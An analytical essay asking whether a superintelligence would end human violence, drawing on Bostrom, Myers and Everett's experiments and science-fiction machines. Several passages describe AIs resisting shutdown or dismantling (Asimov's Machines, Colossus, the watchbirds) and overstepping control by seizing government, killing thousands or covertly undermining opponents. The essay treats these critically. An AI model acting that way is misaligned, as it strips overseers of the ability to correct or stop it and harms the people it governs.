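# Would a superintelligent AI stop human violence? The belief, its roots in science fiction, and whether it follows from intelligence

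## The belief stated as an argument

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. People disagree about how it would treat humans. Some expect it to be moral and peaceful, and to stop people from killing each other, much as the robots do in the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. They usually argue that a mind so much more intelligent than any human's would see that violence is wrong, or at least stupid, and would act accordingly.

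The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made a version of this argument in an Arab News column in October 2026. He writes that the most intelligent people also tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful, because they see more readily how pain and conflict harm everyone, themselves included. He attributes the human appetite for domination to evolution under scarcity and tribal pressure, which a machine need not inherit. He therefore finds it at least plausible that an intelligence far beyond the human level would discover that cruelty and subjugation are self-defeating. He presents this as a "what if", and grants that catastrophe remains possible and that nobody has ever observed intelligence at that scale.

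Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google's experimental lab, Google X, is much less tentative. Fortune (2025) reports his view that AI might replace even "evil" government leaders. He told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, that AI "by definition" will have humanity's best interest in mind (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). If leaders ordered it to shrink the human population, he said, it would eventually conclude that they had given it the wrong objective. He expects 12 to 15 years of dystopia first, with more war, while very intelligent machines still answer to foolish leaders. He thinks life will improve when people hand over control completely.

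It is hard to say how widely people share the belief. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports a survey in which participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. The mean rating was 2.62, below the scale's midpoint of 3 ("somewhat"), so the average participant leaned towards doubt. However, the answers varied a good deal (the standard deviation was 1.29), and the question was about moral intelligence, not peace.

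Many people are optimistic about AI without holding this belief. An essay in Persuasion, written against a proposed ban on superintelligence, calls it far more plausible that AI will save humanity than destroy it. The essay's examples are vaccines and asteroid defence, and it denies that machines will form goals of their own. If that is right, AI is a very good tool, and the people who control it will decide whether to use it to end wars or to win them.

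### What the words mean

The first word to define is "intelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends are. An embezzler who plans a flawless theft shows as much of this skill as the auditor who catches him. A superintelligence would have it in nearly every field. The chess computer Deep Blue does not meet the definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), because it was clever only at chess.

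Rafizadeh warns readers that he does not use "intelligence" in the traditional sense, and by the end of the column he suggests that the most intelligent system would be the one that helps and heals. If kindness is part of what the word means, a superintelligence is kind by definition. The belief then cannot be wrong, but it cannot reassure anyone either, because we have learned nothing about the machines that companies are building. Those might turn out to be superhuman at planning and still not count as "intelligent". As an early sign of superintelligence, Rafizadeh himself cites OpenAI's report that thousands of its AI agents had produced a proof on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. That is intelligence in the narrow sense, and the argument should use the word that way.

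A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Staying switched on would be an instrumental goal for this machine, because it can't count while switched off. It need not value its own survival for any other reason.

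The belief tends to treat moral competence and moral motivation as the same thing. Myers and Everett (2026) separate them in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* Moral competence is the ability to know, predict and explain what is right and wrong. To measure how much of it people see in an agent, they ask how much the agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict whether its actions will turn out morally good or bad, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. Somebody who can tell that kicking a dog would hurt it, and that most people would condemn the kick, has moral competence to that extent. Moral motivation is being moved to do what is right, which they measure with questions about concern to avoid harm, the wish to help, and fairness. Somebody who leaves the dog alone because they don't want it to suffer has moral motivation. An agent can have moral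 competence without moral motivation. Myers and Everett give the example of highly intelligent people with psychopathy, who may understand moral norms quite well and still not feel moved to follow them.

"Peaceful" also needs defining. A peaceful agent does not use violence itself, while a peace-enforcing agent stops others from using it, by force if necessary. A pacifist who refuses to fight but does not stop the war is only peaceful. An armed police force that will shoot a gunman to stop a massacre is only peace-enforcing. An agent can be both when persuading people or locking up their weapons is enough to prevent violence, but otherwise it has to choose. People who hope a superintelligence will end war want it to be both. Rafizadeh mostly describes a peaceful agent, one that supports people without coercing them. Gawdat wants the machine to govern, and a government that ends war has to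 stop people who want to keep fighting.

### The moral route

With those distinctions in hand, the argument from morality runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence would know that violence is wrong.
2. This knowledge would move it not to use violence.
3. The same knowledge would move it to stop people from using violence on each other.
4. It would stop them by means that people could accept.

If all four hold, a superintelligence with enough power would end human violence, and people would have no serious objection to how it did so.

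The first premise concerns moral competence, and even people who worry about superintelligence often grant something close to it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. But the word "know" in the premise is ambiguous. A machine might know only that people call violence wrong, which it could learn by reading what they write. Or it might know that violence really is wrong, which is possible only if there is a moral truth to find, as moral realists believe. That truth would presumably have exceptions, because few people think that someone who fights off a murderer does wrong. The first, weaker reading makes premise 1 easy to defend but premise 2 hard, because it is not obvious why knowing what people disapprove of should move a machine to do anything.

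Premise 2 moves from competence to motivation. Socrates would have accepted it, since he held that no one does wrong knowingly. Bostrom did not assume it. Immediately after allowing that the machine might be the better moral thinker, he added that it would be up to the designers to specify its original motivations. He later generalised the point into the orthogonality thesis, which claims that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

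The step from moral competence to moral behavior is easy to miss. In *Solace*, Thompson (2025) offers evidence that AI systems are growing more ethical as they grow more intelligent, relying on the Defining Issues Test, a test of moral reasoning. He reports that the language model GPT-4 scored 55.68, against an average of 44.1 for university students. That score measures how well GPT-4 reasons about dilemmas, and does not settle how it would treat somebody who stood between it and a goal.

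Premise 3 deserves more attention than it gets. Plenty of people would never hit anyone but also think that most other people's fights are none of their business. A machine might likewise refuse to kill and still believe that humans have a right to govern themselves, even if they do it badly. Premises 2 and 3 are also in some tension, because the more absolutely the machine refuses to use violence, the less it can do about an army that won't listen.

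The argument also depends heavily on premise 4, which concerns the means, as Gawdat's candid account of what machine government might involve shows. He says in his interview that the AI definitely won't allow people to fly back and forth between London and California, and he hopes it will soon crush the few who go on crushing everyone else for money. He also describes a world in which people sleep 23 hours a day in small rooms, wearing headsets, and live whole lives in virtual reality. He calls this a humane way to look after people who no longer work, provided that nobody forces them into it. A population like that would commit very little violence, but many people would still consider it a disaster. If the machine's idea of acceptable means differs from theirs, they get the peace without having agreed to it.

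The argument needs all four premises to be true, so doubts about them accumulate. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows that the argument can be more likely to fail than not even when each premise has fairly generous odds.

### Two routes that do without morality

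Gawdat's own main argument, which he calls the minimum energy principle, relies on efficiency rather than morality. It does not require the machine to know or care that killing is wrong. He argues that the universe tends towards disorder, that intelligence brings order to it, and that more intelligent beings waste less in doing so, just as a sensible founder who can build a business for $200,000 will not spend a million. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and people, so on this view a superintelligence will not want to do it.

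Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, approaches the same idea through the fear that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He asks why it would do so, even if its goals were incompatible with human ones and it regarded people as a threat. It could negotiate with them, deter them, make itself indispensable or leave, since the rest of the Solar System is full of matter and energy. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats extermination as the obvious next step, but it supports at most the conclusion that a superintelligence would leave humanity alone. A superintelligence that moved to the asteroids would do nothing to stop human wars, and Kornetzke's list of its options also includes manipulating people.

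Whether something is waste also depends on the goal. Bartlett saw this difficulty during the interview and asked whether an AI devoted to efficiency would object to his having children. Gawdat replied that life works through abundance, and that for tigers to thrive there need to be more deer, the weakest of which the tigers eat. His example of abundance involves a great deal of killing. The appeal to abundance may be a good reason to want more life in the world, but it is a view about what is worth having and is not part of the minimum energy principle.

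The remaining argument is that the more intelligent minds we know are the more peaceful ones, so a far more intelligent mind would be more peaceful still. This is Rafizadeh's main reason, and Gawdat also uses it when he appeals to what the smartest people say about the future of life on Earth. Thompson, who spent years advising the families of gifted children before he turned to AI, states the pattern outright: "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". His evidence includes Lewis Terman's study of more than 1,500 gifted children, begun in the 1920s, in which nine-year-olds scored at levels more typical of fourteen-year-olds on tests of trustworthiness.

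An advantage of this kind of argument is that nobody has to explain why intelligence and kindness go together or settle whether there are moral truths. The argument requires only that the pattern is real and will continue, but both assumptions are open to question. Gawdat considers only smart people whom ego does not control, which excludes many counterexamples in advance. Thompson attributes the most notorious exception he discusses, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, to a trauma in infancy.

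The harder problem is whether a pattern among humans would also hold for machines. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so even people who seem very different have similar minds. Rafizadeh relies on the same kind of idea when he says that a machine need not inherit the human drive to dominate. But human kindness plausibly evolved too, through long ages of raising children and depending on neighbours. If a machine need not inherit the drive to dominate, it need not inherit kindness either, so the kindness of clever people is weak evidence that a clever machine would be kind.

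### Building such a machine on purpose

Even if all of these routes fail, the conclusion could still be true, because someone might deliberately build a machine to keep the peace. Rafizadeh mentions a related proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, to build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values people as a mother values her child. More generally, Bostrom says that if designers can make a system stably pursue a goal they have chosen, one can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will be more resourceful in doing so the more intelligent it is. The goal of keeping the peace would then come from the builders, and intelligence would make the machine better at achieving it. Bostrom adds that although intelligence can be combined with a chosen goal, doing so is not necessarily easy, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence.

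Gawdat himself hedges in this direction. He told Bartlett that he is building an AI about love and relationships, partly so that the machines that will one day be in charge learn what humans care about. Bartlett eventually conceded that a single AI governing the whole world might work, but only if somebody gave it a clear directive to make humans prosperous, healthy and happy.

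## The Day the Earth Stood Still and other stories of machines that keep the peace

Writers imagined machines that keep the peace long before anybody could try to build one. The best-known are the robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, which 20th Century-Fox released in September 1951. They resemble the machine Bartlett was willing to accept, which works because somebody gave it a clear directive. The plot is less reassuring than the story viewers may remember, in which a wiser civilisation comes to cure humanity of violence.

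### What happens in the film

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a flying saucer lands near the White House, and soldiers with tanks surround it. Two hours later a man in a helmet, Klaatu, walks out and announces that he has come in peace. He takes out a small device, and when it springs open, a nervous soldier shoots him. A huge robot called Gort follows him out of the ship and melts the soldiers' rifles and tanks with a ray from behind its visor, without hurting the soldiers. The wounded Klaatu orders it to stop. He explains that the device was a gift for the President, who could have used it to study life on other planets.

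Klaatu heals overnight in an army hospital and asks to address all the world's leaders together. In Filmsite's summary, *The Day The Earth Stood Still (1951)*, he proposes meeting at the United Nations, which his people know about from Earth's radio broadcasts. The President's secretary answers that the United Nations does not represent every country, and that the heads of state would refuse to sit at the same table. Klaatu slips out of the hospital and rents a room as Carpenter. He befriends another lodger, the widow Helen Benson, and her young son Bobby, who shows him his father's grave at Arlington cemetery. Bobby also takes him to the home of a famous scientist, Jacob Barnhardt. Barnhardt is out, so Klaatu corrects the equations on his blackboard, which gets him a meeting.

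Klaatu tells Barnhardt that Earth now has atomic power and rockets, and will soon be a danger to other planets. Barnhardt offers to gather scientists from around the world to hear the message, and suggests a display of power beforehand so that they will take it seriously. Klaatu stops electricity all over the world for half an hour. According to TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, hospitals and other critical places keep their power, and Barnhardt is gleeful that the demonstration involves no violence.

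Helen's suitor betrays Klaatu, and the army hunts him down. Before a soldier shoots him dead in the street, Klaatu tells Helen that Gort could destroy the Earth if anything happened to him, and teaches her the words that will prevent it, "Klaatu barada nikto". By the time she reaches the ship, Gort has melted the block of plastic the army had encased it in and vaporised two guards. She manages to say the words, and Gort carries her into the ship, fetches Klaatu's body from a police cell and brings him back to life, though only for a limited time.

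Klaatu uses that time to address the scientists. Larry Klaes, who writes about science fiction films for the website Centauri Dreams, transcribes the whole speech. Klaatu explains that the other planets have formed an organisation to protect one another and eliminate aggression completely, and have created a race of robots to police it. "In matters of aggression," he says, "we have given them absolute power over us." The robots act automatically against an aggressor at the first sign of violence, and the penalty is too terrible for anyone to risk, so the planets live without arms or armies. The other planets don't mind how people run the Earth, but if humans threaten to extend their violence, "this Earth of yours will be reduced to a burned-out cinder". Klaatu tells the scientists that humans can join the other planets and live in peace, or carry on and face obliteration, and then he flies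 away.

### Where Gort's goal comes from

Gort's makers gave it the goal of keeping the peace. Klaatu says his people created the robots to patrol the planets and preserve the peace, and he compares this to humans making laws and hiring policemen to enforce them. The inhabitants of those planets already wanted an end to war when they built the robots.

Gort does not need to be especially intelligent. It can fly the ship and work the machine that revives Klaatu, but Klaatu does all the mathematics and persuading. The 1954 radio version, whose script Generic Radio Workshop reproduces, puts more emphasis on Gort's mind, which the narrator describes as an "enormously complex intelligence" with intuition and "a dim power of reason". Gort is a peace-enforcing agent in the terms defined earlier, but not a peaceful one, since it kills two guards. Neither version presents it as a superintelligence,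 so we can't learn much from Gort about what goals a superintelligence would have.

Klaatu's own people make a better case for the belief. *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a Harvard Crimson review from the month after the film opened, describes a planet of men "far more scientifically advanced than earth" who have done away with war. Klaatu says his planets are at peace because the robots would destroy whoever broke the peace, though the review's description might suggest that the science explains it. If intelligence had already made everyone there unwilling to fight, the robots would have nobody to deter.

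A scene cut from the film complicates this a little. In the draft screenplay of February 1951, which Klaes quotes, Klaatu tells Barnhardt that his people have had atomic energy for five thousand years, that they fought their atomic wars thousands of years ago, and that afterwards they fought with bows and arrows. "Then, slowly, we learned that fighting is no solution," he says. A defender of the belief could fairly call that a growth in wisdom, and this wisdom presumably led them to build the robots. But they gained it after atomic wars had reduced them to bows and arrows, and they were already clever enough to split the atom before those wars. Even then, they didn't trust themselves to stay peaceful without a police force.

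In the same draft, Klaatu says that his people were unconcerned as long as humans fought only each other, with primitive tanks and planes. Klaes finds this rather callous. The finished film expresses the same attitude more politely in the line about how Earth runs its own affairs. So Gort has come to stop humans from killing people from other planets, whereas the belief expects a superintelligence to stop humans from killing each other. If Earth joined the organisation, the robots would presumably police it too, but Klaatu threatens obliteration only if the violence spreads.

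Sources also differ on whether anyone could take away the robots' power. In Klaes's transcript, Klaatu says "This power cannot be revoked" immediately after the words about absolute power. That sentence is missing from the version of the speech in G. Scott Huggins's (2019) critical essay for *Sci Phi Journal*, and the radio version omits both the sentence and the reference to absolute power. Washington State University's notes on *The Day the Earth Stood Still* describe the robots as "programmed eliminators" whose reactions nobody can revoke. Scifist's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2020) goes further and describes robots that "obey no masters, and cannot be turned off".

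That is hard to reconcile with what Gort does. It stops once because Klaatu tells it to, and once because Helen recites three words Klaatu taught her. Perhaps such commands work only while Gort is acting as Klaatu's bodyguard, and would fail if one planet had attacked another. The film never settles this, but it matters to anyone who would like to have such a machine. Any mistake in the robots' original instructions is permanent if nobody can revoke their power, but if somebody can, then whoever knows the right words controls the robots.

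### Why a film of 1951 has a robot police force

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The screenwriter, Edmund North, finished his outline on 25 June 1950, the day the Korean War began. According to TCM, the producer Julian Blaustein feared that the studio would drop a film with a message of peace, but Darryl Zanuck, who ran production at Fox, told them to go ahead because it was good entertainment. A pamphlet listed Sam Jaffe, who played Barnhardt, among performers with supposed Communist connections. Blaustein had to insist that Jaffe be allowed to finish his scenes, and Jaffe then made no films for several years.

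Blaustein wanted the film to promote a strong United Nations, and he said so while publicising it, according to the science fiction magazine Reactor. Klaatu's organisation of planets is recognisably a United Nations whose members have given up their armies and cannot defy its police force. The director, Robert Wise, said he normally disliked having actors state a film's message outright. He made an exception here because the whole purpose of the film was for Klaatu to deliver his warning at the end.

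Klaatu's warning is easier to like because he resembles Christ. North intended the parallel, which he called his "private little joke". Klaatu takes the name Carpenter, is killed by the authorities, rises again and ascends into the sky. The censors objected that only God could raise the dead, so the film-makers added a line in which Klaatu says that the power of life and death belongs to "the Almighty Spirit". Viewers who remember Klaatu as a saviour more clearly than they remember his terms may well conclude that advanced beings are kind.

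Critics have disagreed about those terms. Jonathan Rosenbaum (2008), in *Washington Paranoia from the Left and Right*, calls the film an archetypal liberal parable. Booker Horror's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951, Director Robert Wise)* praises it as a courageous statement in favour of international peace and cooperation. Huggins summarises the speech as "Trust and submit to us, or die." He compares it to the policy of massive retaliation that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in the 1950s, under which the United States would answer an attack by reducing the attacker to ashes. Huggins points out that nobody was grateful to Dulles for that policy, and that it did not stop the Soviet Union from invading Hungary. He also sees no reason to trust Klaatu's people with such a weapon more than anyone else, since Klaatu admits that they have not achieved perfection.

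### The story behind the film, and the remake

Blaustein started from "Farewell to the Master", a story by Harry Bates published in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in October 1940. Fox paid $1,000 for the rights, and Bates got half. According to Scifist, the film is better described as "inspired by" the story than "based on" it. The two do have little in common beyond a visitor, a robot and a shooting.

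In Bates's version, the visitors arrive in Washington and the godlike Klaatu introduces himself and the robot, Gnut. A lunatic then shoots Klaatu dead. Gnut stands motionless for so long that people build a museum around it. A reporter, Cliff Sutherland, hides there and discovers that the robot moves at night. It is trying to make a new Klaatu from a recording of his voice. The copy dies because the recording was imperfect. Sutherland suggests that Gnut study the original recording apparatus to learn how to correct the flaws. As the robot prepares to leave, Sutherland begs it to tell its master that the killing was a terrible accident, and Gnut answers, "You misunderstand, I am the master."

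Gnut therefore comes closer than Gort to the machine that people hope for. It answers to nobody and takes no revenge, though it has every reason to be angry. But Bates doesn't explain why it behaves so well, who made it, or what it wants apart from having Klaatu back. It also brings no message about war. TCM's history of the production says Klaatu comes to bring peace in the story as well, but there he dies before he can mention any mission. Klaes wonders whether the robots might secretly be running things in the film too, with Klaatu as a friendly face to put humans at ease. If so, we would know even less about where their goal came from.

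In the 2008 remake, directed by Scott Derrickson, Klaatu is as far ahead of humanity as he was in 1951, but he has come to protect something different. People are destroying the Earth's environment, and because planets that can support complex life are rare, his civilisation has decided to save this one by getting rid of humanity. Gort is now a swarm of tiny insect-like machines that can eat through almost anything. Helen is surprised, as many viewers probably were, to learn that Klaatu's plan to save the Earth doesn't include saving her.

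The second Klaatu's plan to remove humans is an intelligent one if he values the survival of life on Earth in general and thinks humans will not change. He halts the swarm at the last moment because spending time with Helen and her stepson shows him that people are capable of grief and love. Another of his people, who has lived on Earth for decades, agrees that humans are destructive but chooses to die among them because he has come to love them. Neither visitor becomes more intelligent during the film. They change their minds about people because they come to care about them, and a visitor who never came to care would have had no reason to stop.

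### Four machines with orders to protect people

Other writers explored what would happen if machines had kinder instructions than Gort's. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor called Sledge builds humanoid robots whose one Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. He has lived through a war on his home planet fought with weapons based on his own discoveries, and he protects the humanoids' central machine against tampering so that nobody can use it for war.

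The humanoids end war and crime. They also take over cooking and driving, because a kitchen knife can cut somebody and a car can crash, and they forbid any risky pastime. They treat unhappiness as a kind of harm too, so they drug unhappy people and operate on the brains of those for whom drugs are not enough. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, has spent years trying to destroy them. When his last attempt fails, they operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that his invention was a delusion. Underhill, the businessman whose point of view the story follows, hurriedly assures the nearest humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

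Williamson plainly regards this peace as a horror, although the humanoids always follow their order to guard people from harm. He later told an interviewer that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, thinking of the atomic bomb and of inventions made with the best intentions that turn out disastrously in the long run. Sledge meant well and wanted the same thing as people who hope for a peaceful superintelligence, but he built that goal into the machine in a form that nobody could later correct.

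Isaac Asimov was more hopeful. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four computers called the Machines manage the world economy so well that people no longer have anything to fight wars about. Like all of Asimov's robots, they are built to obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, is worried about small failures, such as a steel company producing too much steel and work on a canal falling behind. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are deliberately disobeying the Machines' instructions.

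The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines already know about the disobedience and have allowed for it. They are arranging the small failures themselves so that their opponents lose posts and influence. Over time they have widened the First Law from the individual person to humanity, and since humanity would suffer if anyone dismantled the Machines, they have to protect themselves first. Byerley finds this horrible. Asimov gives the last word to Calvin, who replies that it may be wonderful, because from now on people can avoid every conflict.

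Of the four stories, this one fits the belief best. The Machines understand human welfare better than humans do, and act on that understanding so gently that hardly anyone notices. But engineers built in the concern for welfare from the start, and the Machines' intelligence only reinterprets it. Calvin also admits that nobody can check the new interpretation, because people do not know what the ultimate good of humanity would involve and the Machines can weigh far more factors than people can. Readers who share her optimism have to trust that a rule written to protect individual humans still means something they would approve of after the Machines have generalised it.

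A reader who commented on Huggins's essay asked why Klaatu's people didn't send police robots after only the individuals who looked likely to start a nuclear war. Robert Sheckley had imagined something very similar in "Watchbird" (1953). In the story, the American government wants to abolish murder, so it releases thousands of flying machines that can detect a killer's intention from brain waves and body chemistry and stun him before he strikes. Since some murderers do not give off the usual signals, the engineers add circuits that let the watchbirds learn from experience and share what they learn. They are instructed to prevent murder, defined as violence that stops a living organism from functioning.

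At first the watchbirds work well, and they stop many murderers by shocking them. Then they start applying their definition of murder to cases nobody had thought of. They stun an executioner at the switch and a surgeon at the operating table. They protect cattle from slaughterhouse workers and fish from fishermen. Before long farmers can hardly grow food, because so much of farming involves killing something. The watchbirds also conclude that they are living organisms and that switching one off would be murder.

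The manufacturers respond by building Hawks, faster machines whose only job is to hunt down watchbirds, and they give the Hawks learning circuits too. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things it could kill. Sheckley's watchbirds keep the peace well for the few days when their idea of murder matches everyone else's. More learning makes them better at finding what their definition covers, but it never teaches them what the people who wrote it wanted to prevent. One of the manufacturers, Gelsen, has felt uneasy from the beginning about handing a human problem to a machine, but he goes along with it.

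Colossus, the computer in D. F. Jones's novel of that name (1966) and in Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), has the instruction closest to Gort's. An American government gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles and orders it to defend the nation. Its chief designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain to keep enemies from interfering with it, which also prevents its own side from doing so. In the film, the President says the machine's great merit is that it has no emotions, so it can't act out of fear, hatred or a fit of temper. Rafizadeh hopes for roughly the same from a mind without the human appetite for domination.

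Colossus soon detects a similar computer in the Soviet Union and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles to get it back, and one of the missiles destroys a Soviet town. The computers then merge. When engineers secretly try to disarm the missiles, Colossus detonates two of them in their silos, killing thousands of people. It announces to the world that it was built to prevent war and has now done so. It offers people peace with plenty if they obey, or peace among the unburied dead if they do not. It also promises to end famine and disease, and when it tells Forbin that in time he will come to love it, he answers that he never will.

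This is very nearly Klaatu's speech. In both films a machine with irresistible weapons enforces an end to war, nobody can switch it off, and humanity must choose between submission and destruction. Robert Wise presents this as the best offer humanity will get, while Joseph Sargent ends his film with a man swearing to resist. The terms are nearly the same, except that Colossus intends to run the planet and Klaatu's people say they do not. The films differ most in how Klaatu and Colossus treat people. Viewers have spent an hour with Klaatu and seen him be kind to a fatherless boy, whereas Colossus watches Forbin in his bedroom through a camera and decides how many nights a week he needs with a woman.

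Colossus is also far more intelligent by the end than its designers planned, which makes their situation worse. It thinks of threats they did not foresee and catches them when they plot against it. Its goal is still to prevent war, and as it gets better at pursuing that goal, it finds that the surest method is to govern the human race.

### The Minds of the Culture

The most attractive machine rulers in modern science fiction are probably the Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture, a civilisation in a series of novels beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Minds are superintelligent. They run the starships and the huge artificial worlds on which most people live, they seem to enjoy human company, and they leave people free to do almost anything they like. Nobody needs to earn a living, so there is not much left to fight over. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks explains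 what happens when somebody commits a murder. Other people stop inviting the murderer to parties, and a small robot called a slap-drone follows him around to make sure that he never kills again.

The Minds are not pacifists. In *Consider Phlebas* the Culture is fighting a war against a religious empire, and Banks puts the eventual deaths at more than 800 billion. In several later books it tries to improve crueller societies by sending in agents who spy, manipulate and sometimes assassinate. Banks clearly thinks the Culture means well, but he also gives a good deal of space to characters who have lost people to its schemes. *Look to Windward* (2000) centres on a civil war that killed billions, which the Culture accidentally started while trying to undermine a caste system.

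Banks's essay assumes that the Minds inherit some of their good nature from their makers, perhaps with some deliberate design as well. He concedes that real artificial intelligences might refuse to have anything to do with the people who created them. But he argues that they might quite possibly agree to help with the aims of the civilisation they came from, and that designers could shape their software to make this more likely. In *Look to Windward*, civilisations have tried to build perfect AIs, free of any of their makers' cultural baggage, but these always Sublime at once, leaving the material universe for some other kind of existence. The Minds that stay and look after people are the ones that carry some of their makers' culture.

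## Why people infer morality from intelligence

The Minds, like most of the machines in these stories, owe their good nature at least partly to whoever made them. People who expect a peaceful superintelligence often overlook the makers' role and infer that it will be good because it is very intelligent. Myers and Everett, who separate moral competence from moral motivation, tested whether ordinary people make the same inference. In results published in June 2026, they found that people do, about both humans and machines.

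### The experiments

Myers and Everett ran nine studies, four of them pilots, on people in the United Kingdom recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They report 3,895 participants in total, though the nine samples add up to 3,913. They also say they pre-registered every study, meaning they filed their plans before collecting the data, but their supplement lists Study 1a as an exception while linking to a registration for it. Neither discrepancy matters much to the results.

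In the most informative studies, participants read about an agent of very low intelligence, either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and rated it. Then they read that a breakthrough had rapidly made the agent far more intelligent, and rated it again. OmegaAI's breakthrough was an advance in machine learning, and Tom's was a pill that gave him superhuman intelligence. Nothing else about the agent changed, so participants who rated OmegaAI as more moral the second time had inferred this from its added intelligence. In other studies, Myers and Everett compared participants who read about an intelligent agent with participants who read about an unintelligent one.

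In the first six studies, they asked how moral the AI or the man was. In Study 1a, for example, people rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the unintelligent one at 2.55. These ratings are hard to interpret because a more intelligent machine probably would know more about what people consider wrong, and people who rated it higher may have meant only that.

In the last three studies, they therefore asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation, with three questions on each. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants who followed this instruction knew that OmegaAI would achieve its goals, but not what those goals were.

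In Myers and Everett's Study 2b, OmegaAI's average rating for moral motivation still rose after the breakthrough, from 2.76 to 4.51, while Tom's rose from 3.94 to 4.78. Ratings of moral competence rose more for both (from 2.22 to 4.73 for OmegaAI), as one would expect if people think intelligence helps an agent understand morality.

Myers and Everett report the two rises in motivation as d = 1.07 for the AI and d = 0.56 for the human. Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much the change varied between participants. OmegaAI's rating rose by 1.75 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.64, so d is 1.75 / 1.64, or about 1.07. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly 86% of participants would have raised their rating of the AI's motivation, and 71% their rating of Tom's.

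Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d for changes within each person is not directly comparable with a d for differences between two groups, because it also depends on how strongly people's two answers correlate. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, considers this measure the best summary when the question is about change within a person, as it is here. But a moderate change can produce a large d if nearly everyone's answers shift by a similar amount.

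In Study 3, participants rated how the breakthrough had changed each trait, using a slider from -50 ("drastically reduced") through 0 ("remain the same") to 50 ("drastically increased"). The average rating for moral motivation was 14.2 for OmegaAI (d = 0.92) and 11.8 for Tom (d = 0.89). So people endorse a link between intelligence and moral motivation when asked directly, although OmegaAI's 14.2 is fairly modest compared with the 43 they gave its intelligence.

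Myers and Everett stress that people infer morality from intelligence more strongly for AI than for humans. That would be odd, since there is more reason to expect the two to go together in a social animal. The evidence for this difference is mixed. Study 2b shows it for moral motivation and Study 1b for morality generally, but Studies 2a and 3 show no reliable difference in moral motivation. Even in Study 2b, people rated the AI, OmegaAI, well below the human, Tom, at the lowest level of intelligence and slightly below him at the highest. Perhaps people think that a stupid man can be kind but a stupid program hardly has motives at all, so greater intelligence raises the AI's rating more.

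Myers and Everett also had participants compare the agents with an average person, on a scale from -3 to 3. In the first six studies, participants rated even the more intelligent AI below the average person in morality. In Study 2a they rated it equal to the average person on moral motivation, and in Study 2b slightly higher, at 0.35. These ratings fall far short of the belief that a superintelligence would end war. People with average moral motivation have fought most of the wars in history, so a machine that cared about others as much as they did could not be relied on to stop one.

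Participants were not asked whether OmegaAI would intervene if other people were fighting. The experiments therefore bear on the second premise of the moral argument, that knowing violence is wrong would lead a superintelligence not to use it. They do not measure how many people accept the third premise, that a superintelligence would stop humans from using violence on each other.

### More trust, but not less fear

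People still fear intelligent machines, so they don't simply conclude that an intelligent machine is a good one. The table gives the average ratings of the AI in the eight studies that used a scale from 1 to 7, first for the less intelligent version and then for the more intelligent one. The second column shows moral motivation for Studies 2a and 2b, and morality in general for the others.

| Study | Morality or moral motivation | Trustworthiness | Danger |
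|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

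Ratings of the AI's morality rose in every study, and ratings of trust rose in all but Pilot C. Ratings of danger rose clearly in three of these studies, hardly changed in three others, and fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b. In Study 3, which used the slider, participants said the added intelligence would make the AI both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). Participants in Studies 2b and 3 read much the same story about OmegaAI but gave opposite answers about danger, so how the question is asked probably affects the answer, although the fall in Study 2b was very small (d = -0.17).

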